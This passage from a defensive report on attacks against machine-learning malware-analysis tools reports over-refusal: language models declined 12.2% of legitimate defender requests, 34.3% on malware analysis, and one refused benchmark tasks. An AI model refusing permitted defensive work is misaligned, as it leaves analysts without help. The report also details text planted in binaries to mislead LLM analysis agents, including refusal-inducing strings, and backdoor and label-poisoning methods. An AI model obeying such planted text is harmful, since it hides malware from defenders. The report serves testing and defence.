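Many errors in recovered names only waste the analyst's time, but an attacker who can choose which wrong name the model gives can do more damage. By adding seven instructions, PELICAN made two name-prediction models label functions "init" in 86% and 94% of cases, compared with 1% and 8% for random instructions. Because "init" is a common name for routine setup code, an analyst in a hurry is likely to skip a function with that name.

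Without an attack, the better of the two models still had a precision of only 34%, even though the researchers counted a name as correct if more than 5% of its parts were right.

Type errors are harder to notice. If a model reports that an argument is an integer when it is a pointer (the address of data), the decompiler shows arithmetic where the program reads or changes memory. StateFormer, the most precise of the type-recovery models, was right 97% of the time on ordinary code, but adding three instructions made it wrong on 78% of the functions it had previously got right.

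Language models can also produce the decompiled source code directly. SRE-Bench doesn't test this step separately, because it scores the whole investigation of a protected program. A tester can do so by compiling the model's output and running it on the same inputs as the original program. Some inputs should trigger rare branches, because readable code can handle common cases correctly and still get an important rare one wrong.

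Authorship models try to recognise programmers from habits that survive compilation. In *Adversarial Binaries for Authorship Identification*, Meng, Miller and Jha (2018) attacked a method that used patterns in machine code and decompiled source. Its classifiers identified the right author 91% of the time on average. An attacker with full knowledge of the method could hide the author in 96% of cases and make the program look like a chosen author's work in 46%.

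Some of the features were very easy to manipulate. One of the method's two disassemblers processed the whole file, including parts that Windows or Linux would never load as code. In one example, changing only the features from this disassembler reduced the classifier's accuracy from 90% to 45%. Changing the other disassembler's features as well reduced it to 7%.

The programs were contest entries, each by one person. Malware often has several authors and contains code from elsewhere, so 91% is probably too high for real investigations. A 46% chance of a convincing false author could be worth the effort for a state team that wants another country blamed, especially if the file also contains supporting false names, strings or build dates.

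### How one early mistake spreads

Recovery tools depend on each other's output, and the boundary detector runs near the beginning. If it misses a function, the disassembler may attach the code to the previous function or leave it as unexplained data. If the code is attached, a similarity model computes one vector for both functions, and that vector may not resemble the vector of either function alone. If the code is left as data, the model computes no vector for it. Models that predict names and types have the same problem, and the decompiled code given to an assistant may not show that the function exists.

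Springer and colleagues describe a sample of the Urausy malware in which IDA Pro left some instructions outside any function. Ghidra marked such code as undefined data. Manual examination showed that the instructions did belong to functions. The researchers also cite a survey in which 30 of 61 similarity methods worked at the function level and so depended on identifying functions.

Suppose a program has 20 malicious functions. The tool that finds function boundaries detects 95% of them, and the search puts the right match in the top ten for 80% of the functions it receives. The analyst gets a useful match for 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of the malicious functions, or about 15. If altered padding reduces the boundary tool's detection rate to 30%, the analyst gets a useful match for only 24%, or about 5. The similarity model is as good as before, so its score on a benchmark that supplies complete functions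 would not change.

Overlooking call instructions does similar damage. PELICAN caused one model to miss them in more than 99% of cases. The map of which functions call which then has gaps, and someone who follows it from the start of the program may never reach the malicious part.

Even with the correct function start, a model may not receive the whole function. Zhang and colleagues found that several models were built on the assumption that a function's instructions lie next to each other in the file. An older attack moved some instructions elsewhere and connected them with jumps. The models never received those instructions, so better training couldn't have fixed the error. The software that prepares the input has to follow the jumps and put the function back together.

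Wrong names also spread through decompiled code. Once a tool has wrongly labelled a function "init", the decompiler shows that name everywhere the program calls the function. Each call then looks like new evidence of harmless setup code to the people and models that read it later, although all the labels come from one guess.

### Testing search and recovery

A test of similarity search should report how often the right function ranks first, in the top ten and in the top 100, at several pool sizes, including realistic ones. If the original still scores higher than 99.9% of unrelated functions after an attack, the model looks almost perfect when tested on pairs. In a pool of 1,000 functions, the original would rank about second. The Slack client contains more than 500,000 functions, and in a pool of 500,000 the original would rank about 501st, too far down the list for an analyst to see it.

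Similarity scores alone can mislead. Chen and colleagues disguised vulnerable functions from the encryption library OpenSSL, raising their average similarity to harmless targets from 0.87 to 0.92. The average function in the pool already scored 0.88, so a score of 0.92 doesn't necessarily indicate a close match. The researchers didn't report ranks, so the effect on an analyst's search is unclear. The tester should also search for functions that have no match in the pool and record how often the tool confidently returns a wrong match.

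The queries and the stored functions should come from different compilers and optimisation levels. In Sauger and colleagues' tests without an attack, most models judged pairs almost perfectly when the query and the stored copy came from the same compiler with the same settings. When the optimisation level differed, the right function came first in 17% to 52% of searches and reached the top ten in 39% to 82%. Testers also need to remove duplicate functions from the data, because a model may have memorised them during training.

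The test programs should resemble those the organisation analyses. *A Large Scale Study of AI-based Binary Function Similarity Detection Techniques* criticises earlier evaluations for using small or low-quality data sets and not examining realistic uses. In *EXHIB* (2026), leading models lost up to 30% of their performance on firmware (the built-in software of devices) and on functions that do the same job but come from different source code. Robustness to compiler changes didn't carry over to these functions. This weakness matters more now that AI agents can rewrite malware from scratch.

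Obfuscation needs its own test, with some methods that the model's developers used in training and some that they didn't. Kwon and Koo found that training on a fairly small set of obfuscated functions worked better on obfuscated code than training on a large set of ordinary functions, but models still struggled with both kinds together. The attacks should include random changes, changes guided by the model's scores, and imitation of a harmless function without querying the model. For each attack, the tester should report hiding and impersonation separately, along with the number of added instructions and the rate of apparent success before the attack.

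Comparing a complicated model with simpler tools shows whether it is worth using. *Is Function Similarity Over-Engineered?* (Saul, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark that includes real malware and Windows programs. A simple model that used only a function's raw bytes, with no disassembly, matched the best results in several settings. At least one tool in the comparison should use no machine learning, such as BinDiff for similarity or rev.ng for function starts.

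Tools that don't use machine learning can also fail. PSS, which compares whole programs through the mathematical properties of their graphs, missed Kelpie's hidden keyloggers and wipers in every case when the researchers used a top-ten list. Most of each altered program was still Masscan or Redis, so comparing whole programs gave little sign of the hidden malware. Comparing what the code does is more reliable, but according to *A Survey of Binary Code Similarity* (2019), it takes a great deal of computation for large pieces of code. A tester can still use it to check a few important matches.

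Finally, the tester should run the whole chain on complete files, with padding altered both at random and by an attacker who has studied a similar model. Running the search once with the true function boundaries and once with the recovered ones shows how many failures come from the boundary tool. The tester should report the share of malicious functions for which the analyst receives the right match or a usable name. Tests of authorship models should also include programmers absent from the training data and let the model answer "unknown", because a model that must always choose a name will sometimes pick the wrong person even without an attack.

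## Testing language-model assistants that read binaries

A language-model assistant inherits the mistakes of the tools whose output it reads. It also interprets the words in a file, which gives the malware's author another way to mislead it. Most of the earlier models use those words only as byte patterns or as features to count.

### What the model receives

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens. The sequence usually starts with the developer's standing instructions and the analyst's request, then continues with strings, names, metadata and decompiled code from the file. An agent adds the result of each tool call to the same sequence. The software can mark where the file's material begins and ends, but the model has no separate input for it. ESET calls this an architectural weakness, because nothing reliably separates trusted instructions from untrusted content.

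As with the earlier tools, the malware's author shapes everything in the file. Decompiled code gives the author less freedom than strings, names or metadata, because it has to reflect what the program does. But decompilers often show strings inside the code that uses them, so the author's wording appears there too.

More accurate tools don't solve this problem. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) distinguishes whether a tool recorded something correctly from who controls the recorded content. For example, a monitoring tool can reliably record that a program sent a message, but the malware's author still chooses the message's content.

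Models readily use text in a binary as a shortcut. While Spence and colleagues were building SRE-Bench, they accidentally left the internal name of a hidden feature in one program. An agent found the name by searching the program's strings and used it to find what triggered the feature, without any real reverse engineering. That name was accurate, but a malware author can plant a false one.

### Four failures

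An assistant can follow instructions planted in the sample as though the analyst had written them. It may then skip a check, report that the file is clean, or use a tool unrelated to the analyst's request.

A false statement about the program, for example about its purpose, can also mislead the model. The statement contains no instructions, but the model treats it as evidence. It doesn't have to be elaborate. If one string appears in the output of three tools, a model may count it as three independent findings. An agent may also save a guess in its notes and later treat it as fact.

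Refusing or stopping is a third failure, and it often happens without any attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that student teams sent to language models during a cyber-defence competition. All the requests came from defenders, but the models refused 12.2% of them overall and 34.3% of those about malware analysis. These refusals include answers too vague to use. The models refused requests that mentioned authorisation more often (21.8%) than the rest (11.6%).

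Those models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date, but refusals remain common, as with GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench. Spence and colleagues could not grade any of its runs on the 64 binaries made from games. An attacker who wants a refusal only has to encourage something the model already does. Attackers tried this with GuardBreaker and macOS.Gaslight, and SentinelLABS mentions leaked code from another campaign, Shai-Hulud, that contains a string meant to stop Anthropic's Claude Code from analysing it.

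Token limits and cost can also constrain the assistant. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) describes how token limits restrict the amount of decompiled code a model can consider at once, which makes it harder to see how the parts of a program relate. Disassembly takes up roughly twice as much space, according to Doria and colleagues. On SRE-Bench, protecting the programs multiplied the cost of each point scored by 1.5 for GPT-6 Astra, 3.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9 to 35 for weaker models.

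A simple oversight can have the same effect. *MARS* (Choi, 2026) tested six models on 1,195 Windows and Linux files. Every model failed on eleven files, all malicious, because the software that collected the evidence set no limit on string length and produced between 2.9 and 25.2 megabytes of evidence for each one.

The same planted text can lead to different failures. A model that treats a fake disk-full message as real may stop, continue less carefully, or try to free space. Testers should therefore record what the assistant did, whatever the text was meant to do.

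### The attack on a Ghidra agent

In May 2026, Crawford and colleagues attacked an agent that had access to a decompiler. They connected Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to Ghidra through GhidraMCP, software that lets a model request decompiled functions and other results. They wrote four harmless programs and chose a false description for each. For a program that printed a greeting, for example, they tried to make the agent report that the program printed Fibonacci numbers.

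The planted text did not change the programs' behaviour. The researchers used an automatic search to optimise it for two of the programs, then reused the resulting text in the other two.

The agent gave the false description in all four cases. The same files misled GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model that was not used in the search. It used an extra tool that listed the text each program really printed, but its conclusions did not reflect that list. In one case its output described the contradictory code as a leftover from older work.

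Success with Qwen3-8B on the first two programs was partly due to the method, because the search continued until it found text that worked. The results with the larger model are more informative, but they come from only four trials, all successful. If the true success rate were 47%, four out of four would happen about 5% of the time.

The programs were also tiny, none of them was malware, and the researchers didn't test any commercial models. They expect a person would easily notice the planted text. The experiment shows that access to a decompiler doesn't by itself protect an agent, but a buyer can't use it to estimate how often a current product would fail.

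### ALIBI

*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a false account misleads language models. Its analyser extracts a file's metadata, sections, imported functions and readable strings. A language model receives this evidence, but no decompiled code, and returns a verdict (benign, suspicious, malicious or unknown), a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short explanation.

The researchers took 50 malicious Windows files from MalwareBazaar, a public collection, and used in the main tests the 35 that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged malicious. They added to each file a false but coherent account that presented it as a legitimate product. They left the imports and the executable code unchanged, so all the suspicious evidence was still there. They wrote the account before the test and gave each model one attempt per file.

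Gemini classified 30 of the 35 altered files as benign, but none when the files instead contained text directly instructing the model to change its verdict. The gap is too large to be due to chance, even with only 35 files. The 95% confidence interval for 30 out of 35 is roughly 71% to 94%, while zero out of 35 suggests a true rate no higher than about 8%.

The other two models never gave a benign verdict, but they often gave something milder than "malicious". To measure this, the researchers gave each verdict a number *t*: 0 for benign, 1 for unknown, 2 for suspicious and 3 for malicious. For *n* files that started as malicious, the average drop is

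(1/*n*) Σ (3 − *tᵢ*)

where *tᵢ* is the verdict on file *i* after the attack. The table gives the verdicts on the 35 altered files. The split between "unknown" and "suspicious" follows from the reported averages.

| Model | Benign | Unknown | Suspicious | Malicious | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2.60 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 3 | 22 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 20 | 0.43 |

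For GPT-5.5 Pro, three files dropped by two steps and 22 by one, so the average drop across the 35 files was (3 × 2 + 22 × 1) / 35 = 0.80 steps.

The table probably overstates the effect on GPT and Claude. It counts all 35 files as initially malicious because Gemini had rated them so, regardless of the other models' initial ratings. Choi and colleagues report nine files that GPT rated suspicious both with and without the false account, so the attack probably caused fewer than 25 downgrades.

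Where GPT kept its malicious verdict, its confidence also fell by about 0.07, and Claude's fell by about 0.02. A drop of 0.02 is unlikely to affect a decision. A downgrade from malicious to suspicious matters more because it moves the file down the analysts' queue.

The attack worked better when the account fitted the evidence. A version that claimed the file was harmless without explaining its suspicious features changed 14 of Gemini's 35 verdicts to benign, while one that offered an explanation changed 29. This may also be why the attack was weaker on Linux, where many of the malicious files resembled botnet software for small devices, which was harder to explain away. With an adapted account, Gemini changed its verdict to benign on 16 of 40 malicious Linux files, GPT downgraded one and Claude three.

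The change also affected Windows Defender, which does not use a language model to interpret the account. Defender detected 39 of the 50 original Windows files but missed 10 of those 39 after the change, presumably because the added material altered features it checks.

As a defence, the researchers gave Gemini a new prompt saying that an attacker controls the strings, section names and metadata, and that it must verify any claims in them. In a fresh comparison on the same 35 files, Gemini labelled 29 benign without this prompt and 15 with it. The verdict improved for 14 files and worsened for none. If the prompt had no effect, a split this one-sided would occur about once in 8,000 tries.

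The prompt helped, but the model still judged 42.9% of the files benign. One likely reason is that the evidence contained little that the model could check the claims against. The test also used only Gemini and only malicious files. Legitimate programs describe themselves too, so the prompt might cause many false alarms that this test couldn't reveal.

ALIBI has other limits. The analyser used only static evidence, and an agent that could read the code or see a sandbox log might have noticed that the account was false. The researchers relied on the design of their changes to keep the malware working and did not run the altered files to check. Newer models have since replaced the three they tested.

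### Why ignoring commands isn't enough

A language model can learn to treat a command addressed to it as suspicious from its form alone, because such commands look out of place in a program. A false description of the program is harder to detect because it looks just like a true one. The model can't simply ignore the program's text either, since that text is some of the best evidence for answering the analyst's question about what the program is.

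On Choi's MARS data, a simple text classifier using all the static evidence named the correct malware family for 60% of the Windows files and 82% of the Linux files. Its accuracy was 56% and 81% with only the strings, and 30% and 48% with only the names of imported functions. An assistant that ignored strings as a defence would therefore lose a lot of useful information.

A product description inside a file can mislead an assistant. Suppose a file's imports make it nine times as likely to be malicious as benign, but it also contains a product description of a kind 20 times as common in benign programs as in malware. Combining the two gives odds of 9 to 20 that the file is malicious, so the probability falls from 90% to 31%.

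This reasoning is correct as long as malware rarely contains such descriptions. But a malware author can add one with almost no effort. If many do, the description becomes as common in malware as in benign programs, and the probability should go back to 90%. Language models don't do this calculation explicitly, but they learned what product descriptions usually mean largely from software whose authors had no reason to lie.

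The false account can even make the file look more suspicious. Some of Claude's explanations included the observation that legitimate products rarely contain text excusing their behaviour to reverse engineers. This is a good reason for suspicion, but an attacker who knows about it can write less obviously defensive text.

### Newer models and unstable verdicts

In the MARS study, from October 2026, Choi altered the evidence for 182 files, half of them malicious, and gave it to the newer models Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 31B and GLM-5.2. The prompts already told the models to treat text from the file as untrusted. The models either gave a verdict directly or listed claims about the program, which a fixed formula turned into a verdict. Verdicts of "suspicious" and "malicious" both counted as alerts.

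With direct verdicts, adding benign-looking material reduced the share of malicious files that raised an alert by 4.4 percentage points. This effect is much smaller than ALIBI's, but Choi used fixed material instead of an account designed to explain the suspicious evidence, and didn't count a downgrade to "suspicious" as a success for the attacker. Under that counting rule, GPT-5.5 Pro would have lost three of 35 alerts to ALIBI and Claude Opus 4.7 none, but Gemini 2.5 Pro would still have lost 30.

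Text that resembled instructions had no clear average effect on detection, but it seriously impaired one model. When the models listed claims, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 28 of its 44 alerts on malicious files, while Gemma lost five of 75 and GLM lost none of 64. Large amounts of unrelated text also had no clear average effect on detection, but they made the models 5.5 to 11.0 points worse at recognising benign files when the models gave direct verdicts.

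GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 have published scores for reverse-engineering skill, but there seems to be no comparable test of how they respond to a false description of the code. More skill should help a model check a description against the code, if it has the code and examines it. How readily it accepts a plausible description is a separate matter. Claude and Gemini differed so widely in ALIBI that neither is a good basis for predicting how a new model will behave.

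Verdicts can also change without any attack. Choi ran three models ten times on each of 59 files. With direct verdicts, a model gave the same label all ten times for 63% to 93% of the files, depending on the model and the type of file. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was consistent on only five of 15 malicious Windows files. One run before an attack and one after it therefore can't establish that the attack changed the verdict on a particular file.

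ALIBI used a single run per file, but its main result isn't due to chance, because Gemini returned 30 benign verdicts in one experiment and still returned 29 with a weaker version of the account. The smaller effects on GPT and Claude are less certain.

### A test procedure for assistants

The tester needs several versions of each program and should confirm before the test, as in a classifier test, that they all behave identically. Santos-Grueiro's RARE-Bench uses a clean version, a control with harmless additions and an altered version with misleading ones. If the control also changes the verdict, the assistant may be reacting to extra text of any kind.

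Benign programs need altered versions too, because otherwise an assistant that flags everything would get a perfect score. The benign and malicious programs should also be similar in size, packing, processor type and whether they carry a digital signature. If they differ in these ways, a high score doesn't establish that an assistant understood any of the programs. In MARS, a small classifier that used only these properties and the randomness of the bytes averaged 93.6% accuracy across benign and malicious Windows files, while the language models averaged 92.4% with direct verdicts.

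The misleading additions should cover all four failures: planted commands, false descriptions of the file, text that invites a refusal, and bulk. Published samples are enough to imitate an attacker who copies known tricks. To imitate a more patient attacker, the test team should write new descriptions for particular files and revise them after seeing the assistant's answers. The team also has to check the logs to make sure the text reached the model. If the decompiler cut it off, or the agent never opened that part of the file, a correct verdict is not evidence that the model can resist the text.

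Tests should run the assistant exactly as analysts will use it, with the same prompt, tools, output format and limits. Alternating between the clean and altered versions of a binary prevents a model update from affecting the results for only one of them. Ten runs of each version is a reasonable start, though detecting a rare failure takes more.

Even five runs each of the altered and clean versions can reveal a large effect. Doria and colleagues used an exact test for comparisons of this size. There are 252 ways to divide ten scores into two groups of five, so the probability that all five altered runs would score lower than all five clean ones by chance is 1 in 252, or 0.4%. With three runs of each, it would be 1 in 20.

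For every run, the tester should record:

| Score | What to record |
|---|---|
| Verdict | The label, and whether a malicious file became benign |
| Severity | How many steps the rating fell |
| Confidence | The change between runs that gave the same verdict |
| Refusal | Refusals, unfinished reports and timeouts, each counted separately |
| Tool use | Calls and tokens used, whether the agent opened the malicious code, and any action that the analyst's request doesn't explain |

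An action counts even if the software blocks it, because the attempt shows that the planted text influenced the model. The tester should record attempted and completed actions separately.

Runs without an answer must stay in the results. *CrackMeBench* (2026) gives each agent five minutes and three submissions, and treats a timeout as informative because the agent failed to produce an answer that anyone could check. Suppose a tester runs an assistant ten times on each version of 20 malicious files:

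| Result | Clean, 200 runs | Altered, 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 180 | 110 |
| Suspicious | 10 | 20 |
| Benign | 4 | 10 |
| Refused or unfinished | 6 | 60 |

Across all runs, the assistant flagged 95% of the unaltered versions and 65% of the altered ones. Counting only the runs that finished raises these figures to 98% and 93%, which makes the attack look weak. How much this difference matters depends on what the product does with a missing answer. ESET recommends that a missing answer trigger further checks, in which case the attack causes a delay but doesn't let the malware through.

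These 200 runs cover only 20 files. Ten runs on one file provide a lot of evidence about how the assistant performs on that file but little about how it performs on others, so the tester should calculate the uncertainty from the differences between files.

Written reports are harder to score than verdicts. Doria and colleagues had GPT-5.1 grade their reports, and checked its grading against 96 reports that experts had already graded and a manual review of 200 of its decisions. When a test plants misleading text in a file, the report may quote that text, which may then mislead the grading model too. A person who knows what each program does should therefore check a random sample of the grades, including some for altered files.

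A result also applies only to the model that produced it. Choi used model names that providers can point to a different version at any time, and the provider withdrew two other models. A team that relies on a hosted assistant should keep its test files private and repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the tools change.

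## Checking training data and labels for tampering

The tests so far start with a finished model, but an attacker who gets files into the training data can weaken a model before anyone tests it. Malware classifiers are unusually open to this. Malware changes quickly, so teams often retrain on new files. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) estimates that good detection needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. Benign files are especially hard to cover because they include custom programs and many versions of popular software. Security companies therefore often use files that strangers uploaded, with labels based on the votes of antivirus engines.

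### From a public upload to a training set

A file usually takes this route, and an attacker can act at several points along it:

1. Somebody uploads the file to a service such as VirusTotal. An attacker chooses what is in the file and can upload many variants.
2. The service's antivirus engines scan it. The attacker can't set their verdicts, but can see them and alter the file until they change.
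3. A company or research group downloads the file and the verdicts. The attacker has no control over this choice, though uploading more files improves the odds.
4. A rule turns the votes into a label. One group of researchers labelled Android apps benign if no engine flagged them and malicious if at least four did, and discarded the rest. An attacker who knows the rule knows how many engines to sway.
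5. The team adds files of its own, then trains, tests and releases the model. Files from customers' machines go into the next round, including malware that the current model missed.

*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) simulates evasive malware entering a training set with labels from another classifier. The samples act as adversarial training if those labels are right, but poison the model if they are wrong.

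### Why a backdoored model passes its test

Some poisoning attacks lower a model's overall accuracy until the product misses too much malware or raises too many false alarms to be useful. Narrower attacks change the verdict on one program or protect one malware family. A backdoor is more flexible because the attacker trains the model to classify anything containing a chosen pattern as benign, and can then add that pattern to any malware.

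Suppose a team tests a model on 5,000 malicious and 5,000 benign files, none of which contain the pattern. The attacker has 100 malicious files that contain it.

| | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious test files detected | 4,900 | 4,895 |
| Benign test files passed | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Test accuracy | 98.0% | 97.95% |
| Attacker's 100 files detected | 98 | 3 |

Ordinary retraining could easily change the result on five files. Even if the test set had included ten of the attacker's files with correct labels, accuracy would have dropped by only about another 0.1 percentage points.

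### The early backdoors

Severi and colleagues assumed that the attacker couldn't change any labels. Their attacker adds a pattern to correctly labelled benign programs so that the model learns to associate the pattern with benign software. They designed the pattern using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's score.

They tested this on boosted trees trained on 600,000 EMBER files. With 6,000 poisoned files (1% of the training set), the trees detected less than 3% of the malware that carried the pattern, counting only malware that the clean model had caught. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average.

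That attacker could set any feature to any value found in benign files. The study's tool for editing real programs could control only 17 features, and the trees still detected 56% of the malware marked using them. In a sandbox, only 61–66% of the successfully marked malware kept its malicious behaviour.

They also tried three filters that look for unusual groups of files in the training data. When the pattern used conspicuous values, a filter called Isolation Forest found all 6,000 poisoned files but also discarded about 11,000 clean benign ones. A less conspicuous version of the attack used combinations of values that were already common in benign software. Isolation Forest found only 204 of those poisoned files and discarded 8,927 clean ones. The best of the other filters found 1,607 but discarded more than 115,000 clean files. The less conspicuous pattern was also much less effective,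 since the trees still detected 83% of the malware that carried it.

*Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) makes a backdoor harder to find by limiting which malware it protects. Malware authors have little reason to protect anyone else's malware, so the backdoor's trigger pattern is designed to work in combination with features that the author's own malware family already shares. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of an Android training set with harmless apps. Across ten families, 74% to 98% of the malware carrying the pattern then passed as benign, while the F1 score on ordinary apps stayed at about 0.93. The pattern also hid 9% to 66% of other authors' malware when added to it. A version built from real app code hid 79% to 93% of the malware in three families.

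Four defences failed against the Jigsaw Puzzle backdoor. The strongest, MNTD, trains a separate classifier to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. MNTD scored 0.96 on an ordinary backdoor but no more than 0.57 on Jigsaw Puzzle.

### Backdoors in newer classifiers

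In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) repeated the explanation-guided attack on Windows files from EMBER's 2024 edition, again poisoning 1% of the training set. The two strongest original methods succeeded only about 15% of the time when the researchers added the pattern to randomly chosen benign files, but both succeeded 99% of the time when they chose benign files that resembled malware. A defender who tests a model with randomly chosen poisoned files could therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe.

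Isolation Forest again caught all the poisoned files from those two methods. An attack using less conspicuous values succeeded almost as often, and Isolation Forest caught only 10% of its poisoned files. Utomo and colleagues changed lists of feature values without building working programs, so a real attacker may succeed less often.

Byte-level networks are vulnerable too, though to very different degrees. In *RAMP*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first altered harmless programs so that the model scored them as more malicious, then added the pattern. During retraining, the pattern becomes the easiest feature for the model to use to classify these files as benign. The attacker needs to see the model's scores before the update.

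With 1% poisoning, the attack on MalConv succeeded an average of 65% or 73% of the time over five runs, depending on where the bytes were added. The pattern alone succeeded 5% of the time. These averages don't support the figure of over 90% in the paper's summary. Against MalConvGCG, a later version of the network, the attack succeeded only about 14% of the time on average, but 99% with a pattern from an earlier, more sophisticated attack. Of three defences, one detected none of the marked files at its usual setting, and another lowered the success rate by only 7 percentage points. The third removed the backdoor from MalConvGCG but reduced its accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing.

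### Attacks on the labels

Backdoors that rely on correct labels need many poisoned files in the training data. An attacker who can get files mislabelled needs fewer, because each mislabelled file contradicts what the model would otherwise learn.

In *Trust Under Siege* (2025), Lan, Demetrio and colleagues put small pieces of known malware into harmless Android apps, in a place that common classifiers ignore. The pieces did nothing when the apps ran. All 160 apps they uploaded to VirusTotal were flagged as malicious, by an average of 13 of 62 engines. As a control, they repackaged 20,284 apps without the malware, and no engine flagged any of them.

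They simulated the rest of the attack. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, mislabelling 1% of the training set cut one neural network's detection rate from 55% to 43%, while boosted trees lost only about one percentage point. Targeting a single app took far fewer samples. With five altered copies of TikTok in the training set, about 0.015% of the total, four of the five classifiers flagged the real app in every run at a false positive rate of 1%, and the fifth flagged it in 80% of runs. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, five copies had no effect on two of the classifiers.

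A filter that compares each file's label with those of its nearest neighbours didn't solve the problem, because the altered copies lie close together and all have the same false label. At the stricter setting, the filter also cut one clean model's detection rate from 59% to 12%.

In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited Windows programs so that antivirus engines labelled malicious files harmless and harmless files malicious. Antivirus engines often react to a few particular bytes, whereas a classifier combines evidence from much more of the file, so a small edit can reverse the engines' verdicts while the file still looks nearly the same to the classifier. The researchers edited copies of 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs until the combined label from 13 engines flipped, then trained eight classifiers on the results.

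When the training data contained 100 copies of each program (3.7% of the total), the classifiers misjudged the original, unaltered programs 92% of the time. With five copies of each (0.22%), they misjudged them 56% of the time. F1 on other files fell by at most 0.15 percentage points on average. Six defences left the attack's success rate at 82% or more, but none of them simply limited the number of near-identical files.

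On VirusTotal, the edits raised the average number of engines that flagged the harmless files from 0 to 26. They lowered the average for the malicious files only from 52 to 29, which is still high enough for those files to be labelled malicious under a normal labelling rule. Making a rival's program look dangerous is therefore more practical at present than making malware look harmless.

### Code models and assistants

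All of these experiments attack classifiers. Code-similarity models don't need labels from antivirus votes, since their training examples can come from compiling the same source code in different ways. But a false name or family in the database of known functions misleads analysts even if the model is not retrained. Teams should record who added each entry and why.

A company that rents a language-model assistant usually can't inspect the data the model was trained on, so it has to rely on the provider and on repeated tests. It can control the data it adds itself, such as past reports used for fine-tuning or as reference material. If a wrong verdict enters that collection, later analyses may treat it as fact.

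### Stolen models

Attackers can also copy a model without tampering with it, which is called model theft or model extraction. They send files to the product, record its outputs and train their own model on them. *HODA* (2021) distinguishes two reasons for doing this: avoiding the cost of building a model, and reconnaissance. Malware authors mostly do it for reconnaissance. As with any substitute model, they can test malware on the copy first. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) adds that they can use the real target's outputs to improve the copy.

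The attacker can query a copy of the model without being noticed, and the copy doesn't have to be exact. Severi and colleagues designed a backdoor pattern on a neural network, and the pattern still reduced boosted trees' detection of malware carrying it by about 82%.

A vendor can return labels instead of scores, limit each customer's queries and look for long series of similar files. These measures inconvenience honest customers, who may need the scores. They miss attackers who spread their queries over several accounts, and they can't limit queries to an engine that runs on the attacker's own machine. He and colleagues found that malware detection researchers have studied the theft of models and data too little, so there is less evidence about these defences than about defences against evasion.

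### Five checks before a model is released

**A record of where each sample came from** lets the team remove all of a source's files and retrain if that source later turns out to be hostile. The record should include who submitted the file, when and through which service, every engine's verdict, and the rule that produced the label. Public uploads should stay separate from files that the company collected itself. The record won't reveal which files are poisoned, and attackers can use many accounts or false identities. Storage costs little, but many older collections lack this information.

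**Waiting and independent checks can correct wrong labels.** Antivirus engines may correct their verdicts after a few weeks. Agreement among engines isn't necessarily independent evidence, because a single planted fragment can trigger many of them. A sandbox run or a human analyst provides a better check. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* recommends extra checks for files on which engines disagree, files close to the labelling threshold and files whose label suddenly changed. Even these selective checks can be expensive. If 1% of 100,000 daily files need ten minutes each, the work takes about 21 full-time analysts. Waiting also delays training on new malware. Neither waiting nor independent labelling stops a backdoor made from harmless files, because their labels are correct.

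**The team can limit what any one source contributes** by capping each submitter's share of the training data and the combined weight of each group of near-identical files. The second cap has to be strict, since five copies were enough to make most of Lan's classifiers label TikTok as malware. This cap may make the model worse at recognising legitimate programs that exist in many similar versions, and it misses a backdoor spread over thousands of unrelated programs. Such a backdoor takes more work to plant at a real company, however. If the attack depends on the share of files poisoned, an attacker who needs 1% of a training set of 100 million files must poison a million.

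**The team should compare each new model with the last one on a fixed private set of files.** The set needs labels that don't depend on public votes, and should include important benign programs and samples from every malware family the company follows. The team should look at each verdict that changed, because two models can have the same accuracy and disagree on hundreds of files. Training twice on the same data with different random starting points shows how many changes to expect by chance. The comparison can find a general loss of accuracy or an attack on a program in the set, but not a backdoor whose pattern is absent from the set. Someone also has to add newer files without letting poisoned ones in.

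The team can search for patterns that have too much influence on the model's verdicts. To do this, it can take combinations of features that are common in recently added benign files, add them to known malware and count how many verdicts change to benign. It should test each malware family separately, or it may miss a backdoor like Jigsaw Puzzle. Even then, an attacker can divide a family into smaller groups and protect each with a different pattern. Some patterns will have arisen without tampering, but they are worth fixing too. The search can take a lot of computation. For MNTD, Jigsaw Puzzle trained 4,608 extra models. Filters that discard suspicious files can also remove far more clean data than poisoned data.

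### Evidence from outside the laboratory

None of these studies documents a criminal or a state poisoning a security company's classifier. The closest evidence is the researchers' uploads to VirusTotal, which show that an outsider can get files falsely labelled malicious on a real service, but not that any company trained on those files. VirusTotal deleted Lan and colleagues' files at their request.

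The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that attackers aren't trying, because a good backdoor leaves test results unchanged and a company that found one might not announce it. Still, He and colleagues point out that published backdoor attacks assume a lot of knowledge about the target, which makes them less practical. Most criminals would also find it easier to evade a finished model. Evasion can take fewer than ten queries per sample, whereas poisoning means preparing many files and waiting for a retraining that may not include them. A state team that wants access for years has more reason to wait.

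Sample records, independent labels and a private comparison set also help find malware that was accidentally labelled benign in the training data, so they are worth paying for even if nobody is attacking the data. Training thousands of extra models to look for a backdoor is much harder to justify, except for companies that expect state hackers to target them.

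## Hardening classifiers and code-similarity models

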